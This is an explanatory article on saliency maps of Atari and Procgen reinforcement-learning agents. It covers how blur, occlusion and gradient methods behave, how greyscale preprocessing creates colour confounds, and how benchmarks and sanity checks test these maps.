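# Spurious visual features and colour confounds in saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents

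## How saliency maps of game-playing agents are made, and where colour enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Video games became a common way to test these agents because a game supplies both images for the network's input and a score to learn from.

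A saliency map shows how much an agent's output depends on each region of its input, as measured by a given method. Researchers usually lay it over the game screen as a heat map. A bright patch on the ball in Pong may mean that the agent has learned to track the ball, that it relies on something that merely accompanied reward in training, or that the method responds strongly to a white object on a dark background. Colour makes these explanations harder to tell apart because many agents never receive the colours that a person sees on the screen.

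### From frames to actions

Much later work follows the design in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). Its deep Q-network, or DQN, takes in the last few frames of a game for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The first layers are convolutional, which means that small filters slide across the image and respond to local patterns such as an edge or a dot. A further layer combines the responses from the whole screen, and the output layer has one unit for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18 in the games studied. Each unit outputs a Q-value, the agent's estimate of future reward if it takes that action now. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, except for a share of random moves that keep it exploring. The network is given only the pixels, the changes in score, the signal that a game has ended and the list of possible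 actions, with no information about what a ball or an enemy is.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it sees. A DQN's policy is to choose the action with the largest Q-value. Other agents output a policy directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the algorithm A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) as learning a policy and a value function jointly. In the A3C agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), the network for a game with n actions ends in n + 1 units. The first n give the probability of each action, and the last gives the state value, the agent's estimate of the total future reward from the present situation.

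Subtracting the state value from a Q-value leaves the advantage, which is how much better one action is than the state value by the agent's own estimate:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network with separate branches for the value of the state (V) and the advantage of each action (A), partly because the Q-values of different actions often differ little compared with their size. In the submarine game Seaquest, after training with an improved form of DQN, the average gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions was about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. Almost all of a Q-value there reflects how well the game is going, not which action is best. A saliency map of what changes the Q-value can therefore highlight features that have no influence on the agent's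 choice of action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, make the same point about value-based agents in general.

### The families of saliency method

**Jacobian.** This method measures how fast an output changes as a single pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. That rate is the derivative of the output with respect to the pixel, and the Jacobian is the table of these derivatives for all pixels. Wang and colleagues mapped the absolute value of the derivatives for the state value, |∇ₛV(s)|, and for the advantage of the best action, at two moments in the racing game Enduro. The value map marked the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage map was almost blank when the road was clear and lit up when a car was directly ahead. The calculation takes little compute, but a derivative describes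 only tiny changes from a pixel's current brightness, so it can be small even for an object whose removal would change the output a lot. The maps are also very noisy, which *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) criticises when explaining its own choice of display.

**Perturbation.** The researcher changes a small patch of the frame, for instance by blurring it or covering it with grey, then runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this across the frame produces the map. The edit is a substitute for removing whatever was in the patch. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* introduced the blur version for Atari agents. The maps are clearer than Jacobian maps, but they require many runs of the network per frame and depend on what the researcher puts in place of the original pixels.

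**Object masking.** In 2018 Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, moved from patches to whole objects. They began with template matching: a program slides a small reference picture, say of a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, across the frame and notes where the frame resembles it. The program then paints the object over in the background colour, which gives an altered frame sₒ, and compares the Q-values of the chosen action:

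w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

If the Q-value is 12 with a ghost present and 15 without it, w is −3 and the ghost counts as a "bad" object. A positive w marks a "good" one. The sign is an advantage over a Jacobian map in absolute values, which shows that a region matters but not in which direction. But an object with no template cannot appear on the map, however much the agent relies on it. Painting over an object also imitates its absence only where the background is one flat colour.

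Iyer and colleagues also tested their maps on 40 people. In one task, each participant watched a five-second clip and judged whether three frames of saliency map came from it. The frames came from the clip in half the cases, so guessing would give 50%; participants got 61.0% right. In a harder task, they predicted Pac-Man's next move. The group shown saliency maps was right 58.0% of the time and the group shown ordinary screenshots 56.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

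Unlike the methods above, which are applied after training, an attention layer is part of the agent from the start. In *Free-Lunch Saliency*, this layer comes after the convolutional layers and multiplies the features at each location by a positive weight that it computes. Training tunes the layer for reward along with the rest of the network. To draw the map, the method shades the patch of screen that feeds each location in proportion to that location's weight. Agents with this layer played six Atari games about as well as the standard network. A second design produced sharper maps but scored lower. The weights show how strongly the layer passes on each location's features, but not how later layers use them.

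**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from an output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats LRP as a third category beside gradient and perturbation methods. It also describes an earlier analysis that used LRP to track how DQN agents' relevance maps shifted toward the objects in Breakout during training.

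### What preprocessing leaves of the colour

An Atari frame is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with a palette of 128 colours. Processing these frames directly took a lot of computation, so Mnih and colleagues converted them to greyscale, shrank them to 110 × 84 and cropped out an 84 × 84 square. They cropped only because their graphics-card software required square images. Later pipelines often skip the crop and shrink the whole screen to 84 × 84. Both methods reduce a frame from 100,800 numbers (the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel) to 7,056.

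The network then receives the last four processed frames as a stack, because a single frame may not reveal an object's speed or direction (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* instead used one 80 × 80 grey frame at a time and gave the network a memory. Many pipelines also take the brighter value of each pixel over two successive frames, because Atari games draw some objects only on alternate frames, which makes them flicker.

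Shrinking the image affects small objects most. An object two pixels wide and four high on the original screen shrinks to roughly one pixel by one and a half, and its grey can blend with the background.

The greyscale step replaces three numbers per pixel with one, the luminance. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard formula as part of its Atari pipeline:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

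Each channel runs from 0 to 255. Take a pure red, (255, 0, 0), and a medium green, (0, 130, 0):

- red: 0.299 × 255 = 76.2
- green: 0.587 × 130 = 76.3

Both round to 76. A person can easily tell the two colours apart, but an agent that receives only luminance cannot, however long it trains. A red object on a field of this green would be invisible to it. Object masking would then give a score of about zero, because painting the object green leaves the agent's input unchanged.

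With these unequal weights, the strongest possible green comes to 150 and the strongest possible blue to 29. On a black background, erasing an object in that green therefore changes each of its pixels about five times as much as erasing an object of the same size and shape in that blue. If the network were equally sensitive to pixel changes in both, the green object would score about five times as high on a perturbation map, even if the two played the same role in the game.

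This also limits what a recolouring experiment can show. Changing a red object to the medium green above tests nothing in a greyscale agent. If the object is changed to the strongest green instead, its brightness nearly doubles, so any resulting change in how the agent plays is due to brightness, not hue.

Other agents receive full colour. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates new levels. A Procgen agent receives a 64 × 64 image with three colour channels and, by default, no stack of past frames, because leaving the stack out made little difference to performance. The red and the green above differ by 255 in one channel and 130 in another, so this agent can learn to head for whatever is red. A Jacobian map of such an agent starts out with three values per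 pixel, and merging them into one heat map loses the information about which channel mattered.

Researchers still use both colour and grey input. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on Procgen in colour and on Atari in grey in the same set of experiments. The input can't be inferred from the game alone, since Iyer and colleagues gave their Ms. Pac-Man agent the original colour channels plus an extra channel for each type of object. Anyone reading a saliency map therefore has to check what input that agent received.

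### How a map can mislead

A **method artefact** is high saliency that comes from the method's response to colour, contrast, edges or size rather than from the agent's reliance on the region. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) explain in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* why editing pixels can produce such artefacts. A game draws each frame from an internal state, which includes the positions of objects, but a blurred or patched frame corresponds to no state the game could be in. The network never trained on such frames, so its output for them may mean very little.

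The way to catch an artefact is to hold the frame still and vary everything else. Huber and colleagues did this for five perturbation methods on four Atari games. Their sanity checks measure how far a map depends on the agent's learned parameters: if scrambling the parameters leaves the map much as it was, the map cannot be showing what the agent learned. They also used input degradation, which removes pixels in order of their saliency and follows the effect on the output. I would expect—

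since removing pixels is itself an edit of the frame—this test to share some of the weakness that it should detect. A simpler check is to swap a blur for a black patch, or perturbation for a Jacobian, and see whether the same regions stay bright.

A **spurious feature** is one that the agent uses and that accompanied reward in training, but that does not affect reward under the game's rules. A map that marks such a feature is accurate, so improving the method will not reveal the problem. The score in Enduro is a candidate. Its digits rise as the agent collects reward but do not affect which actions earn more. Wang and colleagues' value map marked the digits, but only a test can show whether the agent's estimate depends on them.

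Agents can learn behaviour that doesn't generalise to new levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels, and these became competent at the first several. When the levels then came in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing general. With ordinary training sets, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on familiar ones. These results do not identify which features the agents relied on. To find that out, a researcher has to break the link between one suspected feature and reward, leave the rest of the game unchanged, and observe the agent's actions and score.

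Intervening on game state is cleaner than editing pixels, because the game itself renders the new frame. But the intervention can still change more than the researcher intended. Moving the player's character, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues borrow the term "fat-hand" for such interventions.

Finally, **a person can misread a valid saliency map**. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. All 46 claims relied on reading the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this.

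People bring strong expectations to a game. In one of Iyer and colleagues' trials, 75% of the participants with screenshots predicted that Pac-Man would turn left for a cherry. The agent instead continued down towards the pellets, as 60% of those with saliency maps had predicted. The map helped by identifying objects, but it could not show a plan, and a claim such as "the agent aims at the gap" is about a plan carried out over many frames. For such a claim, Atrey and colleagues recommend writing down the salient object, what the agent has learned about it, and the behaviour that should result, then changing the game to test whether that behaviour occurs.

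A colour confound, in which an object's colour or brightness explains its saliency or the agent's response to it, can come from the saliency method or from the agent. Suppose a saliency map highlights an enemy for an agent that sees the game in greyscale. If the map highlights the enemy just as strongly after the researcher scrambles the network's parameters, the likely reason is the enemy's contrast. If the highlighting weakens, the researcher can have the game draw the same enemy in the same place in a different shade of grey. If the agent then stops dodging the enemy, it was relying on the shade. Otherwise, it has learned to respond to something else, which may be the enemy's shape or usual position rather than the danger it poses.

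## Hint pixels planted in Atari frames, and the mountains of Enduro

One way to check a saliency method is to build an agent that relies on a known cue and see whether the map marks it. Sam Greydanus and three colleagues at Oregon State University did this for their blur method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They also interpreted maps of agents with no planted cue, and one of those interpretations, about the mountains in the racing game Enduro, is based only on the map.

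### The blur and the score

To measure how much a location (i, j) matters, the method blurs the frame around that location and leaves the rest as it was:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the current frame and A is a copy with a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights fall off with distance, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. M is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, highest at (i, j) and fading with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result is almost completely blurred near the centre of the mask and almost identical to the original frame far from it.

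Earlier perturbation methods often covered the region with a grey square. Greydanus and colleagues objected that a square of constant colour adds new colour and edges, which the network may respond to. They describe their blur as adding uncertainty about position, so the network has less information about exactly where the ball is.

The network then runs on both versions of the frame. The score for the policy is half the squared change in the logits, the raw numbers that the network computes for the actions before it converts them to probabilities:

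S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π stands for the list of logits and I′ for the blurred frame. Suppose a game has three actions with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and a blur over the ball changes them to 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5. The changes are 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in size, so the score is ½ × (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.20. Squaring removes the sign, so the map does not show which action the ball favoured. It also stretches differences: a region that moves the logits twice as far scores four times as high.

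A second map uses the same formula with the state value in place of the logits. The paper usually shows the policy map in blue and the value map in red, which are unrelated to the colours in the game. The method scores every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 × 80 frame requires 16 × 16 = 256 blurred frames, each run through the network separately.

The method blurs only the current frame, and these agents have a memory, so an object can score low because the agent can work out its position from earlier frames. For example, one Pong agent's map showed little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball". The paper's explanation is that the ball moves predictably, so the agent hardly needs to check it in every frame.

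The blur also acts mainly on fine detail. A single white pixel on a black background drops in brightness from 255 to about 5 at the centre of the blur. A patch of sky in one flat shade stays the same, because averaging identical pixels doesn't change them. A blur map therefore gives the middle of a large flat area a score of about zero, even if the agent relies heavily on its shade.

### The planted cue

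For the test, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, one for each action. The pixels' intensities marked the action that a strong expert agent was most likely to take. The researchers then used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to train new agents to predict the expert's choices. The trained agents played the games in the usual way.

The agents with true hints could do well by reading the answer from the hint pixels, and the paper calls them "overfit". Control agents had the same training but with random values in their hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the agents' saliency maps differed clearly in all three games.

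The control agents' frames also had pixels of varying brightness at the top. If the blur score responded only to contrast, the maps of both groups should have lit up there. The difference between the maps is good evidence that the highlight came from what the overfit agents had learned.

The cue was easy to find, though. It was small, sharp-edged, always in the same place and well away from the action, which suits a method that removes fine detail. It also revealed the expert's preferred move in every frame, whereas a feature that merely accompanies reward in ordinary training is usually less reliable. The evidence consists of example frames, with no average score for the hint region. The paper doesn't report testing a trained overfit agent with the hints removed or pointed at the wrong action, which would have shown how much the agent depended on them. In some frames the overfit agents'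 maps also marked the ball, so these agents may have kept some ability to play without the hints.

The method also did poorly in later tests that randomize the network's parameters. The hint-pixel result does not resolve that problem, because it compares two trained networks on one obvious cue.

Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether the maps helped people. They showed 31 students videos of an overfit and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy:

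| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The control agent went from 11 votes to 18, and the overfit agent from 15 to 8. The students also named the main piece of visual information they thought each agent used. For the overfit agent, 67.7% chose the ball when they had only the video, and 67.7% chose the hint pixels when they had the maps.

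The maps clearly changed what people thought the agent was using. Their effect on judgements of robustness is less certain, because everyone saw the plain videos first and no group watched them twice without seeing the maps. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 people did not pick the control agent.

### The same mountains, read two ways

Hint pixels are not part of Breakout, so a viewer who sees them highlighted has an obvious reason to be suspicious. The mountains in Enduro, however, are a normal part of the game. They appear on the horizon as the player overtakes other cars on a winding road, while the weather and time of day change.

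The A3C agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* never passed human baselines in Enduro, Ms. Pac-Man or Frostbite, and the researchers used saliency maps to find out why. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors they had cleared rather than the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that the agent received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. In one Enduro frame, the saliency map highlights the distant mountains but not a nearby blue racer. The researchers write that the agent focuses on the mountains "presumably as a navigation anchor", and they describe such objects as distractors that keep the agent from performing well.

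That statement combines three claims: the policy's output depends on the mountains, the agent steers by them, and this is why it plays badly. The map supports only the first, and only for that frame, provided the highlight is not an artefact of the method. It could be one, because a blur changes sharp details, such as a ridge line against the sky, the most. An agent that has not learned to recognise cars would also miss the blue racer, whether or not it steered by the mountains.

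Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) interpreted the same scenery very differently in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*. They added a "region-sensitive module" to Rainbow, an improved form of DQN. Like the attention layer in *Free-Lunch Saliency*, the module scores each location in the output of the convolutional layers, here a 7 × 7 grid, and weights its features accordingly. It produces several sets of scores in parallel. To draw a map, the method takes the highest score in each set, calculates which input pixels would change it most, and blacks out the rest. Yang and colleagues call each resulting region a "gaze", and Saulières also describes the module as finding the regions on which the agent focuses. The map shows only what affects the module's top scores, though, and several layers lie between those scores and the choice of action.

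In ordinary Enduro driving, one gaze stayed on the player's car and the other moved among the cars ahead. Yang and colleagues concluded from this that the agent ignores the mountains and the sky. Once the agent had passed the day's quota of cars, it could earn no more reward until the next day, and it had learned to stop playing. Shortly before the new day it began to drive again, which gave it a running start, and at that point one gaze moved to the mountains and sky. According to the paper, the agent recognises dawn from the "unique colours of the light gray sky and orange mountains".

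The agent could not have recognised anything as orange, since preprocessing converts every frame to a single greyscale channel, according to the same paper. With the standard luminance formula, an orange of (220, 120, 40) becomes 141, the same as a neutral grey of (141, 141, 141). These values are illustrative and not taken from the game, but they show that the colour contrast a person notices at dawn may be strong, weak or absent in the agent's input.

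The weaker claim that the agent responds to a pattern of brightness seen only around dawn is still plausible. The network receives four frames at a time and has no memory, so it cannot track how long ago it met its quota. If it reliably starts driving just before the new day, something on the screen must prompt it. That could be the sky or the mountains, but also the ground, the road or the other cars, if their shades change at the same time.

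The two interpretations depend heavily on the agent's score, and the saliency maps alone justify neither. Greydanus and colleagues had a weak agent, so they interpreted the mountains as a distraction. Yang and colleagues had a strong agent, which averaged 2,329 in Enduro against 729 for the original DQN, and they compared it to an advanced human player who exploits inconspicuous details.

Neither paper tested its claim by changing the game. Atrey and colleagues list the dawn claim among the many in their survey made without further experiment. Their list does not include the mountain claim.

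### What would settle the two claims

To test whether the agent uses the mountains as a navigation anchor, a researcher would have to move them left or right while the road, the cars and the player stayed put. If it does, its steering should shift in a consistent direction, and by more when the mountains move further. Moving another object of similar size and contrast would show whether any change near the horizon has the same effect. To test whether the mountains hold the agent back, a researcher would also have to train new agents on a version without them. If the mountains are to blame, those agents should learn to avoid cars and overtake more of them.

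Even a positive result would not make the mountains a spurious feature. If they slide across the screen as the road bends, they carry information about the next turn that an agent could reasonably use.

Testing the dawn claim requires changing the display independently of the game clock. One version of the game would show the dawn shades in the middle of the night, and another would keep the night shades until after the new day had begun. An agent that relies on the dawn shades should start driving early in the first version and late in the second. Changing the sky, the mountains and the ground one at a time would then identify which of them matters. Each test would measure how long before or after the start of the day the agent begins to accelerate.

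This agent receives only luminance, so testing the effect of hue would require training another agent on full-colour frames and then swapping the orange for another colour of the same luminance. A blur map cannot replace these tests because it is barely sensitive to the shade of a flat sky.

### From known cues to unknown ones

The hint-pixel experiment shows that people can confirm a planted cue, but it doesn't test whether they can discover one that nobody has told them about. The most thorough test of that comes from image classification. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets they attached an irrelevant signal to one class: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or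 a blurred background.

They tested whether a network had picked up the signal by adding it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. A network counted as "spurious" if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as "normal" only if the rate stayed below 10% for every signal and class. The hint-pixel study had no such check.

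The researchers then compared saliency maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. They count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results below are for the text tag and the simplest method, which maps the absolute value of the derivatives. A "tag-only map" is an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Comparison | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
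|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, against a tag-only map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against a tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Spurious against normal network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The first row corresponds to the hint-pixel result: the maps mark the tag fairly well when it is in the picture and the network uses it. But the second row is nearly as high, and higher for dog breeds, so the maps also marked the tag for networks that did not use it. This is an artefact of the method. The control agents' maps in the Atari experiment did not have this problem, so it may depend on which method is used. Adebayo and colleagues tested four methods based on derivatives and none that blurs the input.

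The third row represents a user who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning in this case. The evidence is less clear-cut, because the two networks' maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But a user normally has only one network and no clean version to compare it with, and a somewhat different map does not show what is wrong. For the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

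A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, had similar results. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible spurious signals. For the spurious classifier, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who saw saliency maps, with or without the warning. The maps made people less willing to recommend the classifier but did not lead them to reject it. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had the warning and used a different tool, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user chooses in advance.

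Other researchers dispute how general this failure is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanation methods detect spurious correlations unknown to the user, and its subtitle claims that some of these methods "may be effective".

A person examining one of these classifiers may never pick an image with a tag, but an agent playing the game it trained on will keep encountering the cues it learned there, and a saliency video covers thousands of frames. The hint pixels were on screen in every frame. The method must still respond to the cue, and the viewer must recognise the highlighted region as suspicious, which is hard when the region belongs to the game. A change in the shade of the whole sky is unlikely to meet either condition because, like the blurred background, it has no small, distinct object for a map to mark.

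## Black, grey and blurred patches: how the occlusion colour changes the map

A blur leaves a flat sky unchanged, but a black patch changes every pixel of sky that it covers. A very simple model shows how much this choice can matter. Let the model's output equal the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The score is the size of the change in output when a patch covers that pixel:

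score = |brightness of the pixel − brightness of the patch|

Suppose the game has a dark background with a brightness of 0.1. It also has sprites, which are small movable pictures such as a ghost or a ball. The score depends on what occupies the pixel and on the colour of the patch:

| What occupies the pixel | Black patch (0) | Mid-grey patch (0.5) | Background-coloured patch (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
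| Bright sprite (0.9) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Dim sprite (0.3) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Black sprite (0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Empty background (0.1) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The model has learned nothing about sprites, so all of these differences come from brightness. The bright sprite scores three times as high as the dim one under a black patch, twice as high under grey and four times as high under the background colour. The black sprite scores zero under a black patch and the highest of any region under a grey one. The grey patch also gives empty background the same score as the bright sprite, because a grey square on a dark screen looks like a new object. Only the background-coloured patch gives empty background a score of zero.

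A blur would dim a small bright sprite but leave the middle of a large one unchanged, as with the flat sky. A Jacobian map needs no patch, but it would not help here because the derivative is 1 whatever the pixel shows, so sprites and empty background get the same score.

### Five methods on four games

In a trained network, these effects of brightness mix with what the agent has learned. Huber, Limmer and André measured the result in their benchmark. They trained one DQN agent on each of four games: Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite. DQN plays Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two badly. The agents received the usual stack of four greyscale frames, and the researchers tested five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game:

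- **Occlusion Sensitivity** moves a small square of one colour across the frame and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls.
- **Noise Sensitivity** is the benchmark's name for the blur method used in the hint-pixel experiment.
- **RISE** hides random parts of the frame many times over. A pixel scores high if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
- **LIME** divides the frame into "superpixels", which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar properties, such as colour. It blacks out different combinations of them and fits a simple formula that predicts the Q-value from the superpixels still visible. The weights in the formula are the scores.
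- **SARFA** works with any kind of patch and scores changes specific to the chosen action.

RISE and LIME both darken or blacken what they hide, and the main tests used black patches for Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA. Only Noise Sensitivity used something else. Shade also affects LIME before it hides anything, because an enemy that is the same grey as the ground may end up in the same superpixel and share its score.

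To compare the maps, Huber and colleagues used an insertion metric. It tests whether the pixels that a map ranks highest do the most to restore the agent's output:

1. Replace the whole frame with a fill, either black or random noise. In the noise version, each pixel gets a random brightness between 0 and 1.
2. Uncover the 84 pixels that the map ranks highest, about 1.2% of the frame.
3. Run the network and record its output for the action that the map is meant to explain.
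4. Uncover the next 84 pixels and run the network again, until the whole frame is visible.
5. Plot the recorded outputs as a curve and measure the area under it.

A good ranking should make the output rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. The researchers did not use the reverse test, deletion, which hides the highest-ranked pixels first, because it is too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. They divided each Q-value by that of the original frame, so every Q-value curve ends at 1. They also scored maps of random numbers for comparison.

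These are the average scores for Q-values, with black and grey versions of Occlusion Sensitivity:

| Game | Fill used in the test | Black patches | Grey patches | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Noise | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite | Black | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite | Noise | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | Black | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
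| Space Invaders | Noise | −0.70 | 0.07 | −1.10 |
| Breakout | Black | 3.16 | 1.99 | 2.13 |
| Breakout | Noise | −0.72 | −0.83 | −2.21 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, black patches did better than every other method when the test used black, but worse than a random map when the test used noise. Grey patches did the opposite. The same reversal appears in Frostbite and, more weakly, in Space Invaders, where black patches still beat the random map on noise. Breakout is an exception, because grey patches did slightly worse than black ones even on noise, and LIME did best on most measures.

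Grey patches probably suit the noise test because random pixels between 0 and 1 have an average brightness of 0.5. The reversal is easiest to understand for a pixel that lowers the output as it brightens, perhaps because an enemy could appear there. Suppose the output falls by exactly as much as the brightness rises, and the pixel shows empty background at 0.1. Replacing a black patch with the real pixel lowers the output by 0.1, but replacing a mid-grey patch with it raises the output by 0.4. The same empty spot can therefore rank low on one map and high on the other.

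The highest scores need careful interpretation because a curve that rose steadily from 0 to 1 would have an area of only about 0.5, close to what random maps scored on black in three of the games. A score of 3 means that partly uncovered frames often had much higher Q-values than the original frame. This could happen because Occlusion Sensitivity ranks pixels first if hiding them lowers the Q-value and last if hiding them raises it. Early in the test, a Ms. Pac-Man frame might therefore show the pellets but not the ghosts, which would look like a better position than the real one. Huber and colleagues did not test this explanation.

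If it is right, the metric favours methods that separate good objects from bad ones. Noise Sensitivity cannot separate them because it squares its changes, which removes their sign. In Ms. Pac-Man, it scored 0.66 with black patches and 0.75 with noise, close to the random map's score both times.

The scores also vary a lot between states, with standard deviations of 3.2 for the 3.08 average and 3.5 for the 2.98 average. Part of this spread may come from dividing by the original Q-value, which ranged from about 1 to about 50 in Ms. Pac-Man. The benchmark used only one agent per game, so it is unclear whether another agent trained on Breakout would again be the exception.

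Huber and colleagues looked for settings that worked with both black and noise fills. They tested 4,918 combinations across the methods and, among those that took no more than about three seconds per map, chose the best using a score that combined the black and noise tests. For Occlusion Sensitivity, a 2 × 2 black patch had a combined score of 2.33, against 0.26 for a grey patch of the same size. The black patch's very good results on the black test made up for its poor results on the noise test, so the combined score hid this weakness.

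### Blurring is also a choice of fill

Researchers adopted blurring partly to avoid choosing a colour. To see whether it succeeded, Huber and colleagues ran SARFA with both black and blurred circles. The scores below are for the advantage, which they estimated as the chosen action's Q-value minus the average over all actions:

| Game | Fill used in the test | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur | Random map |
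|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Black | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Noise | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.22 |
| Frostbite | Black | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Frostbite | Noise | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

Blurring behaved much like a grey patch. It did well on noise and much less well on black. This may be because a blur dims a bright object and also spreads its brightness over the dark pixels around it, so the area turns greyish instead of black.

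If one paper blurs the frame and another blacks out patches, their maps can differ even for the same agent and frame. A reader who compares agents across the two papers without knowing this could easily conclude that the agents rely on different objects.

### Randomising the network layer by layer

For their sanity checks, Huber and colleagues used a randomisation test that Adebayo and others had proposed for image classifiers in 2018:

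1. Make a map for the trained agent.
2. Replace the parameters of the output layer with random numbers and make a new map of the same frame.
3. Randomise the layer before it as well, make another map, and continue back to the first layer.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

They measured similarity by comparing the order in which the maps rank the pixels, by using the structural similarity measure from the X-ray study, and by comparing the edges in the maps. They compared the original map with both each new map and its negative, and kept the higher result so that a change of sign would not count as a difference. Pairs of random maps had average similarities below 0.04 on all three measures.

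Most of the methods passed. The exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps depended little on the parameters of the output layer. This is a serious fault because that layer produces the Q-values.

To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. Huber and colleagues think the original formula picks up any general disturbance in the output because it adds up the squared changes for all actions.

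A small network shows how this can happen. Its last hidden layer has two units, and there are two actions. The value of the chosen action is twice unit 2, and the value of the other action is twice unit 1. Blurring region A changes unit 1 by 3, and blurring region B changes unit 2 by 1. Swapping the two actions' weights then stands in for randomising the output layer:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
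| All actions, original weights | ½ × (0² + 6²) = 18 | ½ × (2² + 0²) = 2 |
| All actions, swapped weights | ½ × (6² + 0²) = 18 | ½ × (0² + 2²) = 2 |
| Chosen action only, original weights | 0 | 2 |
| Chosen action only, swapped weights | 6 | 0 |

The map for the chosen action reverses, but the all-action map does not change, although the network now computes the value of the chosen action from a different unit.

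This fault does not necessarily undermine the hint-pixel result, because the overfit and control agents were trained separately and could therefore differ in every layer, not only the last one.

LIME had a smaller problem, in that its maps passed on two of the measures but kept very similar edges after randomisation. This is probably because LIME draws its superpixel boundaries from the frame before it runs the network. Those edges are an artefact of the method, even if the scores inside them depend on what the agent has learned.

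A map can pass the randomisation test without being informative, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such checks as necessary but not sufficient. The test also cannot identify the right fill, since blur and black circles gave almost the same results for Noise Sensitivity.

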